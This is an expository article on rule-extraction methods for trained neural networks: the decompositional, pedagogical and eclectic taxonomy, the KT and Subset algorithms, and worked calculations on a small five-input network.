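# Decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic methods for extracting rules from neural networks

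## Neural networks, rules and the task of extraction

Rule extraction produces a symbolic description, such as a set of if-then rules or a decision tree, of what a trained neural network computes. It became a research subject in machine learning in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Neural networks of that period diagnosed diseases, sorted sonar echoes and found genes in DNA, often with good accuracy. But Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, called them black boxes that could not explain how a given input leads to a given output. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might not reach their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Their survey sorted extraction methods into decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic ones, according to how much of the network's internal structure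 each method uses.

People wanted rules for several reasons. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a network wants to know why the patient falls into that class, and a short rule can supply the reason. Whoever approves the network for use wants to check it beforehand. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, argued that it is hard to trust a network on real problems unless people can understand its decisions. A scientist with a large body of data may care more about what the network has learned than about the network itself. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, pointed out that a learning system may find relationships that nobody had noticed, and that people can review them only if they can read the model. Builders of expert systems, which are programs that reason from explicit rules, hoped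 to get those rules from trained networks because, as Baron describes, getting them from human experts was slow.

Other programs learn readable models directly from data, but Craven argues that neural networks are still worth using because, on some problems, they classify new cases better than the common symbolic learners. He cites several comparisons published between 1989 and 1991. The case for extraction therefore depends on the problem. If a decision tree learned from the data does as well as the network, training a network and extracting rules from it gains little, unless the network is already in use and somebody has to check it.

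### How a feed-forward network computes

A feed-forward network consists of simple processing units in layers. Each unit has an activation, a number that typically lies between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 1. The input units hold the features of a case, usually with one unit for a real-valued feature such as a cholesterol level and n units for a feature with n possible values. The output units hold the network's answer. One or more layers of hidden units lie between the input and output units. Signals travel only from the inputs, through the hidden layers, to the outputs.

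Every hidden and output unit does the same two things. First it adds up its inputs, each multiplied by the weight of the connection it arrives on, and adds a constant of its own, the bias. The result is the unit's net input:

net_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j + θ_i

Here a_j is the activation of unit j, w_ij is the weight on the connection from unit j to unit i, and θ_i is the bias of unit i. (Some papers, Towell and Shavlik's among them, subtract the bias instead of adding it, which reverses its sign and changes nothing else.) Then the unit passes the net input through a transfer function to get its activation. A common choice is the logistic function:

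a_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−net_i))

A net input of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, 5 gives about 0.993, and −5 gives about 0.007. The function is a smooth version of a switch that turns on when the net input passes zero.

The usual training method is backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) presented in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Training starts from small random weights and measures the error, for instance as half the sum of the squared differences between the actual and desired outputs. It then applies the chain rule backwards from the output layer to find how the error changes with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times.

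The user needs a decision procedure to turn the activations into a class. If the network has one output unit, the procedure might be "predict yes if the activation exceeds 0.5". If it has one output unit per class, the procedure is usually "predict the class whose unit is most active". An extracted rule always describes the network together with this procedure.

### Why the weights are hard to read

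Anyone can print out a trained network's layout, transfer functions, weights and biases, which together completely define what it computes. One obstacle to understanding them is that there are so many. According to Craven, a typical network of the time had hundreds or thousands of parameters, though a single parameter would usually not be hard to understand.

Even a tiny network can be opaque, because its inputs also interact. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs is symmetrical about its centre. A single input on its own is no evidence either way. The trained network solved the task with two hidden units. In each of them, the weights from mirror-image positions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancels to zero. The negative bias then keeps both hidden units off, and the output unit's positive bias turns it on.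 An asymmetrical pattern leaves a remainder that is positive in one hidden unit and negative in the other, so one of them comes on and suppresses the output. The three sizes of weight are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which ensures that two different half-patterns cannot cancel. The first input's weights do not show whether it counts for or against symmetry, because that depends on the sixth input.

The third obstacle is how hidden units encode concepts. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrast two schemes. In a local representation, each concept has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts. Networks trained by backpropagation often learn distributed representations. One example from 1986 learned the family relations of 24 people, 12 English and 12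 Italian, and had to represent them all in a group of six hidden units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded the generation and a third the branch of the family, so each person was represented by a pattern over all six.

In that case the researchers could still say what some of the units meant, because they knew the family trees and had added a small weight decay during training to make the weights easier to interpret. Baron describes similar successes elsewhere, such as a network that learned the opening call in bridge, where one hidden unit's input tracked the number of points in the hand and others counted the cards in a suit. Each interpretation required knowledge of the particular subject, and Baron complains that none gave a general procedure. Rules offered the same target in every subject.

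### Conjunctive rules, m-of-n rules and decision trees

A conjunctive rule is an if-then rule that applies only when all its conditions hold, such as "if the patient is over sixty and has high blood pressure, then predict disease". For on-off features, each condition is a feature or its negation, as in "x1 and not x5".

An m-of-n rule holds when at least m of its n listed conditions hold. "At least 2 of fever, cough and headache" is a 2-of-3 rule. Towell and Shavlik note that this form includes conjunctive rules, where m equals n and all the conditions must hold, as well as rules where m equals 1 and any single condition is enough. A single 5-of-10 rule replaces 252 conjunctive rules, one for each way of picking five conditions from ten.

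A decision tree arranges its tests in a branching order. Craven illustrates this with an invented tree for heart disease. The root node tests the patient's resting electrocardiogram, which has three possible results, each with its own branch. A lower node tests whether cholesterol is above 200. A case follows the branches that match its values until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. Each path from root to leaf is therefore equivalent to a conjunctive rule. Every case reaches exactly one leaf, but separate rules may overlap or leave some cases uncovered, so a rule set often needs a default class for the uncovered cases.

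C4.5, one of the two most widely used tree-learning programs of the time, grows such a tree from training examples, starting at the root. It picks a test, splits the examples by their results and treats each part in the same way. To choose the test it measures the uncertainty about the class in a set S of examples as

info(S) = −Σ_j p_j log₂ p_j

where p_j is the share of the examples that belong to class j. A set with only one class scores 0, and an even mixture of two classes scores 1. The information gain of a test is info(S) minus the average score of the parts after the split, weighted by their sizes. In its simplest form, the program takes the test with the largest gain.

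### A rule for one unit, checked by hand

Craven illustrates the extraction task with a small network. It has five Boolean inputs, x1 to x5 (activation 1 for true, 0 for false), one output unit, y, and no hidden layer. The weights from x1 to x5 are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. The output unit uses a hard threshold instead of the logistic function, so its activation is 1 if the net input is above zero and 0 otherwise.

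A rule is valid if the network agrees with it on every combination of inputs it covers. The rule "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then y" fixes three inputs and leaves x3 and x4 free, so it covers four combinations. The fixed inputs and the bias give a net input of 6 + 4 + 0 − 9 = 1. The free inputs add 4 if x3 is true and nothing otherwise, since the weight of x4 is 0. The net input therefore lies between 1 and 5, so the unit is on in all four cases and the rule is valid. The thesis gives 6 as the most that x3 and x4 can add, which does not match the weights. *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (Craven and Shavlik, 1997) prints the same example with the correct figure of 4. The error does not affect the rule's validity, which depends only on the smallest possible net input.

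A valid rule may still carry conditions it does not need. "If x1 and x2 and x4 and not x5, then y" is also valid, but the condition on x4 is dead weight. A maximally general rule is a valid rule that becomes invalid if any one condition is dropped. The check takes one line of arithmetic for each condition:

| Conditions | Smallest net input | Largest net input | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 and not x5 | 1 | 5 | yes |
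| x1 and x2 | −3 | 5 | no |
| x1 and not x5 | −3 | 5 | no |
| x2 and not x5 | −5 | 5 | no |

Without "not x5", for instance, the rule also covers the input where x1, x2 and x5 are true and x3 is false. The net input is then 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3, so the unit is off. Each of the three shortened rules covers at least one input for which the unit is off, so the original rule is maximally general.

A systematic search will also find the network's two other maximally general rules for y, "x1 and x2 and x3" and "x1 and x3 and not x5". Together, the three rules require x1 to be true along with at least 2 of the conditions x2, x3 and not x5. This is the 2-of-3 pattern again, and it arises because the three conditions' weights all have magnitude 4. A decision tree can express the same thing, but it needs six internal nodes if it tests one input at a time.

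Craven observes that an exact description of this kind always exists when the inputs and classes are discrete, because the number of possible input combinations is finite. This example has 32, but a network with thirty on-off inputs has more than a billion, and its complete set of rules may be far too long to read. Most practical methods therefore produce an approximate description.

### Accuracy and fidelity

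An approximate description needs a score, which can measure accuracy or fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the description (or the network) classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the description and the network agree, whether or not they are right.

The five-input network shows how accuracy and fidelity can differ. Suppose that the true concept is "x1 and x2" and that the test set contains each of the 32 possible inputs once. The network misclassifies four of them, so its accuracy is 28/32, or 87.5%. The description "y if x1 and x2, otherwise not y" has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of only 87.5%, because it disagrees with the network on the four inputs that the network gets wrong. This description would help a scientist looking for the pattern in the data, but it would mislead an engineer checking the network before release, because it leaves out all of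 the network's mistakes.

Craven defines the extraction task as producing, from a trained network and its training data, a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions, a property called fidelity. He adds that a good method should scale to large networks and should not require a special architecture or training. These aims conflict. Towell and Shavlik write that the only way to limit the kinds of errors that extracted rules make, relative to a network of reasonable complexity, is to copy a unit and all its links. They attribute most of the errors to the combined effect of many small weights, each too weak to be included in a rule.

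Perfect fidelity on a test set also does not prove that a rule is valid. The rule "If x1 and x2, then y" disagrees with the example network only on inputs where x1, x2 and x5 are true and x3 is false. If the test data contain no such input, the rule will match the network on every test case it covers but fail on the first new case of this kind.

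## The 1995 taxonomy and its three labels

The arithmetic for the five-input network proved a rule valid from the weights alone. Someone who could see only the network's inputs and outputs would have to test all four combinations that the rule covers. A rule with three conditions on thirty on-off inputs covers about 134 million combinations. But a method that uses the weights depends on how the network is built, and it may fail on a network of another design. When Andrews and colleagues classified the extraction methods of their day in 1995, one of their criteria was a method's use of the network's internals.

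### The five criteria

Researchers call the scheme the ADT taxonomy, after its authors' initials. In *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Jacobsson (2006) lists the taxonomy's five criteria as expressive power, translucency, portability, rule quality and algorithmic complexity.

Expressive power is the kind of description that a method produces. Jacobsson, who also draws on later papers by Tickle and his co-authors, lists four kinds. Propositional rules are plain if-then rules like those for the five-input network. Nonconventional logic includes fuzzy rules, whose conditions can hold to a degree, so a 58-year-old patient may count as mostly "old". First-order rules contain variables and quantifiers, as in "for all x, y and z, if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z". A finite-state machine is a set of states with instructions for moving between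 them as symbols arrive.

Translucency is the degree to which a method looks inside the network, and the three labels mark positions on it.

Portability is the range of network designs that a method can handle. Craven calls much the same property generality. Some methods lack it because they need special training. Blasig (1994), for example, used a cost function that pushes weights towards −6, 0 or 6, so that each unit translates directly into one rule. Other methods need a special architecture. Tan (1994) turned the parts of a Fuzzy ARTMAP network into rules, but this method does not work on ordinary networks. Craven objects that such methods avoid the problem, because if an ordinary network is the best learner for a task, training a more readable one does not make the best learner any easier to understand.

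The four parts of rule quality are accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Researchers often measure comprehensibility by the size of the rule set. Consistency is the extent to which a method extracts equivalent rules from different networks trained on the same task. Two training runs on the same data usually end with different weights, and a scientist would like to get the same rules from both. But if the two networks classify some cases differently, faithful rules for them must also differ, so low consistency does not always indicate a flaw in the method. A method can also become more consistent by becoming less faithful.

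Algorithmic complexity describes how the time and memory a method needs grow with the size of the network and the problem. According to Jacobsson, Andrews and colleagues found that authors seldom analysed it. Golea showed in 1996 that rule extraction can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. Practical methods take shortcuts, and Jacobsson considers it unclear how these affect the expected time and memory.

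Duch, in *Understanding the data*, gives a different list from Jacobsson's, with six respects in which extraction methods differ. He leaves out portability and adds specialised training schemes and the treatment of linguistic variables, which are words such as "high" or "old" that stand for ranges of numbers. The two lists are closer than they look, since a method that needs special training is less portable. Jacobsson's list is the safer guide to what Andrews and colleagues proposed in their 1995 survey, because he attributes his five criteria to them by name, whereas Duch cites the survey just above his list without attributing the list to it.

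### Decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic

A decompositional method describes hidden and output units one by one and then combines the descriptions. Craven illustrates the procedure with a network of five inputs, three hidden units (h1, h2 and h3) and one output unit, y. The method first finds a description for each unit in terms of the units that feed it:

- h1 if x1 and x2
- h2 if x2 and x3 and x4
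- h3 if x5
- y if h1 or h2 or h3

Substituting the first three lines into the last gives "y if (x1 and x2) or (x2 and x3 and x4) or x5". This rule contains no hidden units, although the method needed them to derive it.

The substitution is safe only if the hidden units are always close to fully on or fully off, but logistic units can also take values in between. Suppose an output unit has a bias of −3 and a weight of 4 from each of two hidden units. If either hidden unit is fully on, the net input is at least 1, so the rule for the output unit is "y if h1 or h2". If both hidden units instead have an activation of 0.45, the rule treats them as off and predicts "not y". The actual net input is 0.45 × 4 + 0.45 × 4 − 3 = 0.6, so the network predicts y. Craven warns that hidden units in trained networks often have such intermediate activations.

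A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and relates its outputs directly to its inputs. RULENEG, which Pop, Hayward and Diederich described in 1994, needs only the network's outputs. According to Duch, it takes an input that the rules found so far do not classify correctly, reverses one feature at a time, and checks how the network classifies each changed input. If the class changes, the feature becomes a condition of a new rule.

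The five-input network with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and bias −9 is a convenient test. The starting input has x1 and x2 true and the rest false, and the network predicts y for it. The net inputs below explain the network's answers, but RULENEG would use only the last column.

| Feature reversed | Net input | Network's class |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | y |
| x1 | −5 | not y |
| x2 | −3 | not y |
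| x3 | 5 | y |
| x4 | 1 | y |
| x5 | −3 | not y |

The class changes for x1, x2 and x5, so the new rule is "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then y". This is one of the network's maximally general rules, and finding it took six queries.

The result depends on the starting point. If the procedure had started with x1, x2 and x3 true and the other two false, only reversing x1 would have changed the class. The rule would then have been "if x1, then y", which contradicts the network's output on 8 of the 16 inputs it covers. All three conditions in the network's 2-of-3 pattern (x2, x3 and not x5) hold here, so reversing any one of them leaves the class unchanged. Testing one feature at a time therefore cannot show that reversing two would change the class, which a method that reads the weights would detect immediately.

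An eclectic method uses knowledge of the network's internals to help learn rules that relate inputs to outputs. One example is DEDEC, which Tickle, Orlowski and Diederich described in 1994. According to Duch, DEDEC uses the weights to rank the inputs by importance, selects cases with the important features and gives those cases to a symbolic learning program, which produces the rules. Jacobsson defines an eclectic method more loosely, as one with aspects of both other types. That definition would cover almost any method that is neither purely decompositional nor purely pedagogical.

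### Where the labels came from

Saito and Nakano published a black-box extraction method in 1988, before the survey. It tests candidate rules by running the network on chosen inputs. As Craven describes it, the method first switches on only the inputs that the rule requires to be true and checks that the network predicts the rule's class. Then it also switches on the inputs that the rule requires to be false and checks that the prediction changes. If both checks succeed, it accepts the rule.

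Such a test can accept a rule that is too general. In Craven's example, "x1 and not x2 and not x3 and not x4" is a valid rule for the network, but a search that allows only two negated conditions may stop at "x1 and not x2 and not x3" and accept that rule.

Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, proposed treating extraction as a learning problem instead of a search problem. Their method learns from the training examples and from the network's answers to queries. They reported that it was more efficient than conventional search-based methods. The abstract of a talk on the same line of work, *Extracting Comprehensible Symbolic Representations from Trained Neural Networks*, defines the target concept as the network itself. The method therefore tries to recover what the network computes, including its mistakes, rather than the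 true pattern behind the data, as an ordinary learning program would. The network serves as the teacher, which fits the label "pedagogical".

Neither "pedagogical" nor "decompositional" appears in the abstract of Craven and Shavlik's 1994 paper. Craven's thesis, published a year after the 1995 survey, sorts earlier methods under other names, though he writes of "decomposing" a network. Jacobsson credits the three types to Andrews and colleagues. Craven and Shavlik probably supplied the idea of learning from the network, and Andrews and colleagues the three-way scheme. It is uncertain whether anyone used "decompositional" before them.

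### Craven's local and global methods

Craven makes his own division between local and global methods. A local method breaks a multi-layer network into single-layer networks and extracts rules for each hidden and output unit in terms of the units connected to it. A global method extracts rules that describe the output classes directly in terms of the inputs. He judges that local methods usually need less computation but are less widely applicable.

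They need less computation because a single unit is simpler than a network. With n on-off features there are 3^n possible conjunctive rules, since each feature can appear as is, appear negated or be absent. A global search must consider all of them, because hidden units can make a feature count for a class in one context and against it in another. For a single unit whose inputs lie between 0 and 1, the sign of each weight determines whether the feature pushes the unit on or off. A feature with a positive weight can only help turn the unit on, so a rule for "on" never needs its negation, and the number of candidates falls to 2^n. The five-input network has 32 candidates instead of 243. With thirty inputs there are about a billion instead of about 200 trillion, which is still too many to check one by one.

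A drawback of local methods is the length of their rule sets. Craven observes that these tend to grow with the number of hidden units, even when a larger network computes nothing more complicated than a smaller one. The rules may also be hard to interpret if the network has learned a distributed representation, because a rule for one hidden unit then describes parts of several concepts but no complete concept.

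Local methods are decompositional in the survey's terms. Global methods, however, are not all pedagogical, because Craven's division concerns what the extracted rules describe, and translucency concerns what the method examines. For example, Tchoumatchenko and Ganascia's (1994) method is global but reads the weights. For each class, it lists feature values that count as evidence for or against the class, and it assigns a new case to the class with the most matches. Training uses a cost function that draws the weights towards −1, 0 and 1. The method then uses the signs of the weights along every path from an input to a class's output unit to decide whether the input is evidence for the class, evidence against it or neutral.

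Craven criticizes this method for ignoring how hidden units combine several inputs. This would matter for the symmetry detector of Rumelhart and colleagues, where each of the six inputs has one path to the output that counts for symmetry and an equally strong one that counts against it. The two paths cancel, so the method would presumably classify every input as neutral and extract no rules, even though the network solves its task perfectly.

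### Three questions on one axis

Placing a method on the single scale of translucency requires answering three separate questions: whether it uses the weights, whether it describes individual units, and whether it learns from the network's outputs. In the clearest cases, all three answers support the same placement. Fu's KT algorithm searches the weights entering each unit for conjunctive rules about that unit, without querying the network. RULENEG does not use the weights at all. For other methods, the answers conflict. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, uses the weights to calculate a range of possible activations for every unit, a technique called validity interval analysis, but his rules refer only to inputs and outputs.

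| Method | Reads the weights? | Writes rules for single units? | Learns from the network's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT | yes | yes | no |
| RULENEG | no | no | yes |
| Saito and Nakano | no | no | no, uses them only to test candidate rules |
| DEDEC | yes | no | yes |
| Tchoumatchenko and Ganascia | yes | no | no |
| Validity interval analysis | yes | no, but sets a range for each unit | no |

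KT is decompositional, RULENEG is pedagogical and DEDEC is eclectic. Saito and Nakano's method is also pedagogical if the label requires only that the network be treated as a black box, although the method involves no learning. Tchoumatchenko and Ganascia's method fits only the loose definition of "eclectic". It uses the weights, so it does not treat the network as a black box, but it does not describe individual units or learn from the network's answers. Validity interval analysis also fits only the loose definition. Duch calls it a global method but also describes it as assigning an interval to every unit in the network.

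The separate answers are more useful than the label when choosing a method. Someone who can send inputs to a network but cannot see its weights has to rule out every method with a "yes" in the first column, whatever its label. Someone who wants to know what a particular hidden unit contributes needs a method with a "yes" in the second column, and KT is the only one of these six that has it.

### The revision of 1998

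Andrews, Diederich and Tickle did not regard their 1995 scheme as finished. *The truth is in there* (1997) argued that the field needed a rigorous taxonomy for ideas to spread systematically. In *Truth will come to light* (1998), Tickle, Andrews and colleagues applied the scheme to a cross-section of current methods for feed-forward networks and extended it to other networks, including recurrent ones, and to explanations other than rules. They conceded that the subject had until recently been a disparate collection of empirical results and still needed a consistent theory. Jacobsson reports that the paper also added a fourth label, "compositional", between the existing types, for methods that analyse groups of units together, though the paper's abstract does not mention it.

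Recurrent networks made such a label necessary. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates its internal state, a list of hidden activations, from the previous state and the new item. Its memory is spread across the whole list, so a rule about one unit describes little of it. Jacobsson finds four steps in most extraction methods for these networks. The method divides the continuous space of states into finitely many regions, feeds the network inputs while recording the states and outputs, builds a finite-state machine from the recorded moves between regions, and, in many cases, reduces the machine to the smallest equivalent one. From 1991 on, Giles and colleagues divided the range of each of N hidden units into q equal intervals, which gives q^N regions, though a network typically visits only a few of them. Starting from the initial state, they tried every input symbol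 and followed the moves until they found no new regions. They suggested starting with q = 2 and raising it until the machine classified all the training sequences correctly. The division loses information, because two states in the same region may lead to different regions on the same input. Giles and colleagues continued only from the first state they met in each region, which guaranteed exactly one move for each symbol from each region.

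The fourth label did not make translucency more informative for these networks, because all the methods in Jacobsson's review work on groups of units, except for one pedagogical method by Vahed and Omlin. He therefore classified them mainly by the type of machine they produce, how they divide the state space and how they generate states. A method that described a feed-forward network one whole layer at a time would also fall between "decompositional" and "pedagogical", since it would describe the inside of the network but not individual units.

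Researchers still cite the original survey by Andrews and colleagues. The publisher's page lists 966 citing works, including a 2023 survey of neural-symbolic learning, which combines neural networks with logical rules, and a 2024 article on explaining the answers of knowledge graph embeddings, which encode facts as lists of numbers. This count does not measure how many of the citing works use the three labels.

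## The KT and Subset searches for single-unit rules

KT and Subset apply the simplest decompositional idea. Both treat every hidden and output unit as either on (activation near 1) or off (activation near 0), and both search for sets of conditions that guarantee that a unit is on. Under this assumption, a connection with a weight of 4 adds 4 to the next unit's net input when its source is on and nothing when it is off. Both methods can therefore find rules by adding up weights to check which conditions keep the net input above zero for all values of the remaining inputs.

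### KT on the five-input network

KT, short for Knowledgetron, comes from Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*. It handles networks with one or more layers and produces confirming rules, which give conditions for a unit to be on, and disconfirming rules, which give conditions for it to be off. Corbett-Clark (1998), in *Explanation from Neural Networks*, describes the version that Fu published in 1994:

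1. Search the weights entering a hidden unit for combinations of inputs that force its activation above or below a threshold.
2. Write each combination as a rule that has a temporary symbol for the hidden unit as its conclusion.
3. Do the same for the units in the later layers, up to the outputs.
4. Substitute the rules into one another until the temporary symbols disappear.
5. Drop conditions from the rules until the accuracy on the training data changes significantly.

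KT requires discrete inputs, and it limits the depth of the search, which is the number of conditions in a rule.

The five-input network, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, shows how the search in step 1 can work. Before any condition is in place, the worst case for turning the unit on has x1 to x4 false and x5 true, which gives a net input of −9 − 4 = −13. Each condition rules out one unfavourable value and so raises the worst case by the size of its weight. Requiring x1 adds 6, requiring x2, x3 or "not x5" adds 4 each, and requiring x4 adds nothing. For a set S of conditions,

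lowest net input = θ + Σ_(w_j < 0) w_j + Σ_(j in S) |w_j|

where θ is the bias. The rule is valid if the result is above zero, so the conditions in this network need a combined weight of more than 13.

A search that starts with the largest weights and moves from short rules to longer ones needs only eight tests:

| Conditions | Lowest net input | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | −7 | no |
| x1, x2 | −3 | no |
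| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | yes |
| x1, x2, not x5 | 1 | yes |
| x1, x2, x4 | −3 | no |
| x1, x3, not x5 | 1 | yes |
| x2, x3, not x5 | −1 | no |
| x2, x3, not x5, x4 | −1 | no |

The three valid sets are the network's three maximally general rules for y. The search never tests x2 alone, because x1 has the largest weight and has already failed alone. For the same reason, it skips every other pair once x1 and x2 fail together. It also need not test any larger set that contains a valid one, since the added conditions would be superfluous.

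The search for disconfirming rules starts from the highest possible net input, which is 6 + 4 + 4 − 9 = 5, when x1, x2 and x3 are true and x5 is false. Making x1 false lowers this to −1, so "if not x1, then not y" is valid on its own. Making x2 false, x3 false or x5 true lowers it by only 4, so two of these changes are needed to turn the unit off. The network therefore has four disconfirming rules, one with a single condition and three with two conditions.

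The last step of KT weakens the search's guarantee, because the training data may contain no case showing that a dropped condition was necessary.

### Why the search stays exponential

The signs of the weights reduce the number of candidate rules for a unit with n inputs from 3^n to 2^n. A depth limit of k reduces it further, to the number of ways of choosing at most k conditions from n:

Σ_(i = 0 to k) C(n, i)

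For thirty inputs and at most three conditions, this gives 4,526 candidates. The same limit without the signs would leave 34,281.

Because of the limit, the search misses longer rules. With a limit of two conditions, a search of the five-input network would find no confirming rules but all four disconfirming rules, which describe the network exactly if y is the default class. This is one practical reason to search in both directions, though many units need long rules in both.

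Testing the largest weights first saves work without losing rules. According to Craven, Sethi and Yoo showed in 1994 that the number of candidates visited then grows no faster than

√(2n/π) · 2^n / n

For thirty inputs, the expression comes to about 156 million, roughly 85% fewer than the full 1.07 billion candidates, but each further input still nearly doubles the work. Krishnan's 1996 COMBO method also sorts the weights and then goes through the combinations in a fixed order. Corbett-Clark describes it as very similar to KT but more efficient, and still exponential because the search is exhaustive.

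A more efficient search could not remove the problem, because the number of rules can itself grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, suppose a unit has thirty equal positive weights and turns on when at least fifteen of its inputs are true. Each choice of fifteen inputs gives a maximally general rule, and there are 155,117,520 such choices. A method that lists all the conjunctive rules must therefore produce 155,117,520 rules, although a single 15-of-30 rule covers them all.

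### How Subset differs from KT

Towell and Shavlik wrote Subset as a "straw man" against which to test their own M-of-N method. They considered it fundamentally similar to Fu's algorithm and regarded algorithms of this type as the state of the art in the published literature. The simplest version of Subset tries every single connection, then every pair, and so on, and finally removes the rules that a more general rule makes redundant.

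The version they used in their experiments separates positive from negative weights. For each hidden and output unit, it takes these steps:

1. Find up to β_p sets of positively weighted inputs whose combined weight exceeds the unit's threshold, which is the bias with its sign reversed.
2. For each positive set, find up to β_n minimal sets of negatively weighted inputs that are strong enough to cancel the surplus over the threshold.
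3. Write a rule that turns the unit on when every input in the positive set is on and none of the negative sets is completely on.

The five-input network has a threshold of 9. The positive set {x1, x2} has a weight of 10 and a surplus of 1, which x5, with a weight of −4, can cancel. This gives the rule "x1 and x2 and not x5". The set {x1, x3} gives the corresponding rule with x3. The set {x1, x2, x3} has a weight of 14 and a surplus of 5, which x5 cannot cancel, so its rule needs no negative condition. Subset therefore finds the same three rules as the earlier search. The example also shows why the positive sets need not be minimal, since {x1, x2, x3} contains {x1, x2} but only the larger set still exceeds the threshold when x5 is active.

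The main difference between KT and Subset is that KT limits the number of conditions in a rule, while Subset limits the number of sets it collects. Towell and Shavlik chose to limit the number of sets because some rules in one of their DNA problems needed many conditions, so even the smallest safe limit on rule length could have required the program to consider more than 100,000 sets. They also pointed out that a limit that suits one subject may not suit another.

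The two limits in Subset cause opposite errors. If β_p is too small, the program misses some ways of turning the unit on, so the rules leave it off when it should be on. With β_p = 2, for example, the search might stop after {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} and miss the case in which x1, x2, x3 and x5 are all true. If β_n is too small, a rule may lack a necessary exception and so turn the unit on when it should be off.

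### Chaining the rules together

Substituting the rules for one layer into those for the next is easy when the connections are positive, because a condition such as "h is on" can be replaced by the conditions of any confirming rule for h. Negative connections also require a description of when h is off.

Suppose that the five-input unit is a hidden unit, h, and that a second hidden unit, g, is on exactly when x4 is true. The output unit has weights of 6 from g and −6 from h, and a bias of −3. Its net input is 3 if g is on and h is off, and at most −3 otherwise, so its rule is "output if g and not h". Replacing g with x4 and "not h" with the four disconfirming rules gives:

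- output if x4 and not x1
- output if x4 and not x2 and not x3
- output if x4 and not x2 and x5
- output if x4 and not x3 and x5

The number of rules can multiply at each substitution. If an output rule refers to three hidden units with ten rules each, there are 1,000 combinations to write out, minus any that contradict themselves or repeat others.

Towell and Shavlik instead kept the hidden units in their rules. They worked with KBANN, a program that turns rough rules from experts into a network and then trains it. Each important hidden unit in such a network starts with a meaning, such as "minus35", the name of a region of DNA. An extracted rule can then read "promoter if minus35 and minus10", with separate rules for the two regions. Such rules are shorter and easier to follow, but they depend on a second assumption, that training does not change what the units mean. Towell and Shavlik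 found that the meanings were usually quite stable in the networks they examined. Hidden units in an ordinary network start from random weights, so they have no initial meanings to preserve.

Subset writes rules only for when a unit is on, so it treats a unit as off whenever none of its rules applies. A missed rule in one layer can therefore wrongly turn on a unit in the next. If Subset misses a rule for unit h, it sometimes treats h as off when h is on, and the rule "output if g and not h" can then wrongly turn the output on.

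### What happens when a unit is half on

The errors that intermediate activations cause can grow from layer to layer. If the network's inputs are all exactly 0 or 1, a complete set of rules correctly identifies which units in the first hidden layer have a net input above zero. Errors start after that layer, because the next one receives the units' actual activations, which may lie between 0 and 1.

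In a chain of three logistic units, h feeds g with a weight of 6, and g feeds the output, y, with a weight of 8. The biases are −2 for g and −5 for y. In one case, h has a net input of 0 and therefore an activation of 0.5. Treating the units as switches gives the rules "g if h" and "y if g".

| Unit | Actual net input | Actual activation | Value according to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0 | 0.50 | off |
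| g | 6 × 0.50 − 2 = 1 | 0.73 | off |
| y | 8 × 0.73 − 5 = 0.85 | 0.70 | off |

The network predicts y, but the rules predict "not y". The first rounding moves h by 0.5, the most that rounding to the nearer end can move any activation. By the next layer the gap grows to 0.73, because the rules have put g on the wrong side of the threshold. Counting 0.5 as "on" would correct this case but cause errors in others. For example, if g had a bias of −4, the rule would still be "g if h" and would turn g on, although the actual net input would be 3 − 4 = −1.

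The risk that rounding makes a rule wrong depends on the weights as well as the activations. Rounding an input shifts the next unit's net input by the rounding error times the size of the weight. A unit's rule is safe for a given case if the net input calculated from the rounded values is further from zero than the sum of these shifts. For g, the calculated net input is −2 and the shift is 3, so the rule fails. If h had an activation of 0.007, the shift would be only 0.04.

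Towell and Shavlik did not think the assumption particularly restrictive, because a small change to the logistic function makes it steeper:

a_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−s · net_i))

With s = 5, a net input of 1 gives an activation of 0.993 instead of 0.73. But changing s after training also changes what the network computes, so the rules may describe a different network. Craven notes that Fu dealt with this during training by using steep transfer functions, and Corbett-Clark adds that Fu effectively set the weights from the inputs to large values before training began. Thrun objected that this kind of rule extraction depends on such preparation and cannot be applied to every network trained by backpropagation.

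The evidence on whether trained units behave like switches depends on the kind of network. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier paper on Subset, reports that trained KBANN networks supported the assumption. But those networks began as translations of if-then rules, so their units started out behaving much like switches. Craven's warning about intermediate activations applied to trained networks more generally, and he thought the assumption was also poor for many output units. For example, if a network has one output unit per class and the two most active have activations of 0.4 and 0.3, the network predicts the first class, but on/off rules treat both units as off and predict neither class.

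### Results with KT and Subset

Fu tested KT on detecting wind shear, a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction, from infrared sensors, and reported success. According to Corbett-Clark, the 1994 version was more accurate than C4.5 at classifying iris flowers by species and equally accurate at predicting hepatitis outcomes and diagnosing an underactive thyroid. KT needed five rules for the irises, a problem that Corbett-Clark calls straightforward. Fu did not report the number of rules for the two medical problems, so it is unclear whether a doctor could have read them. Krishnan's COMBO needed four rules for the irises and made as many errors as the network. These comparisons of accuracy do not show how often the rules agreed with the network on individual cases.

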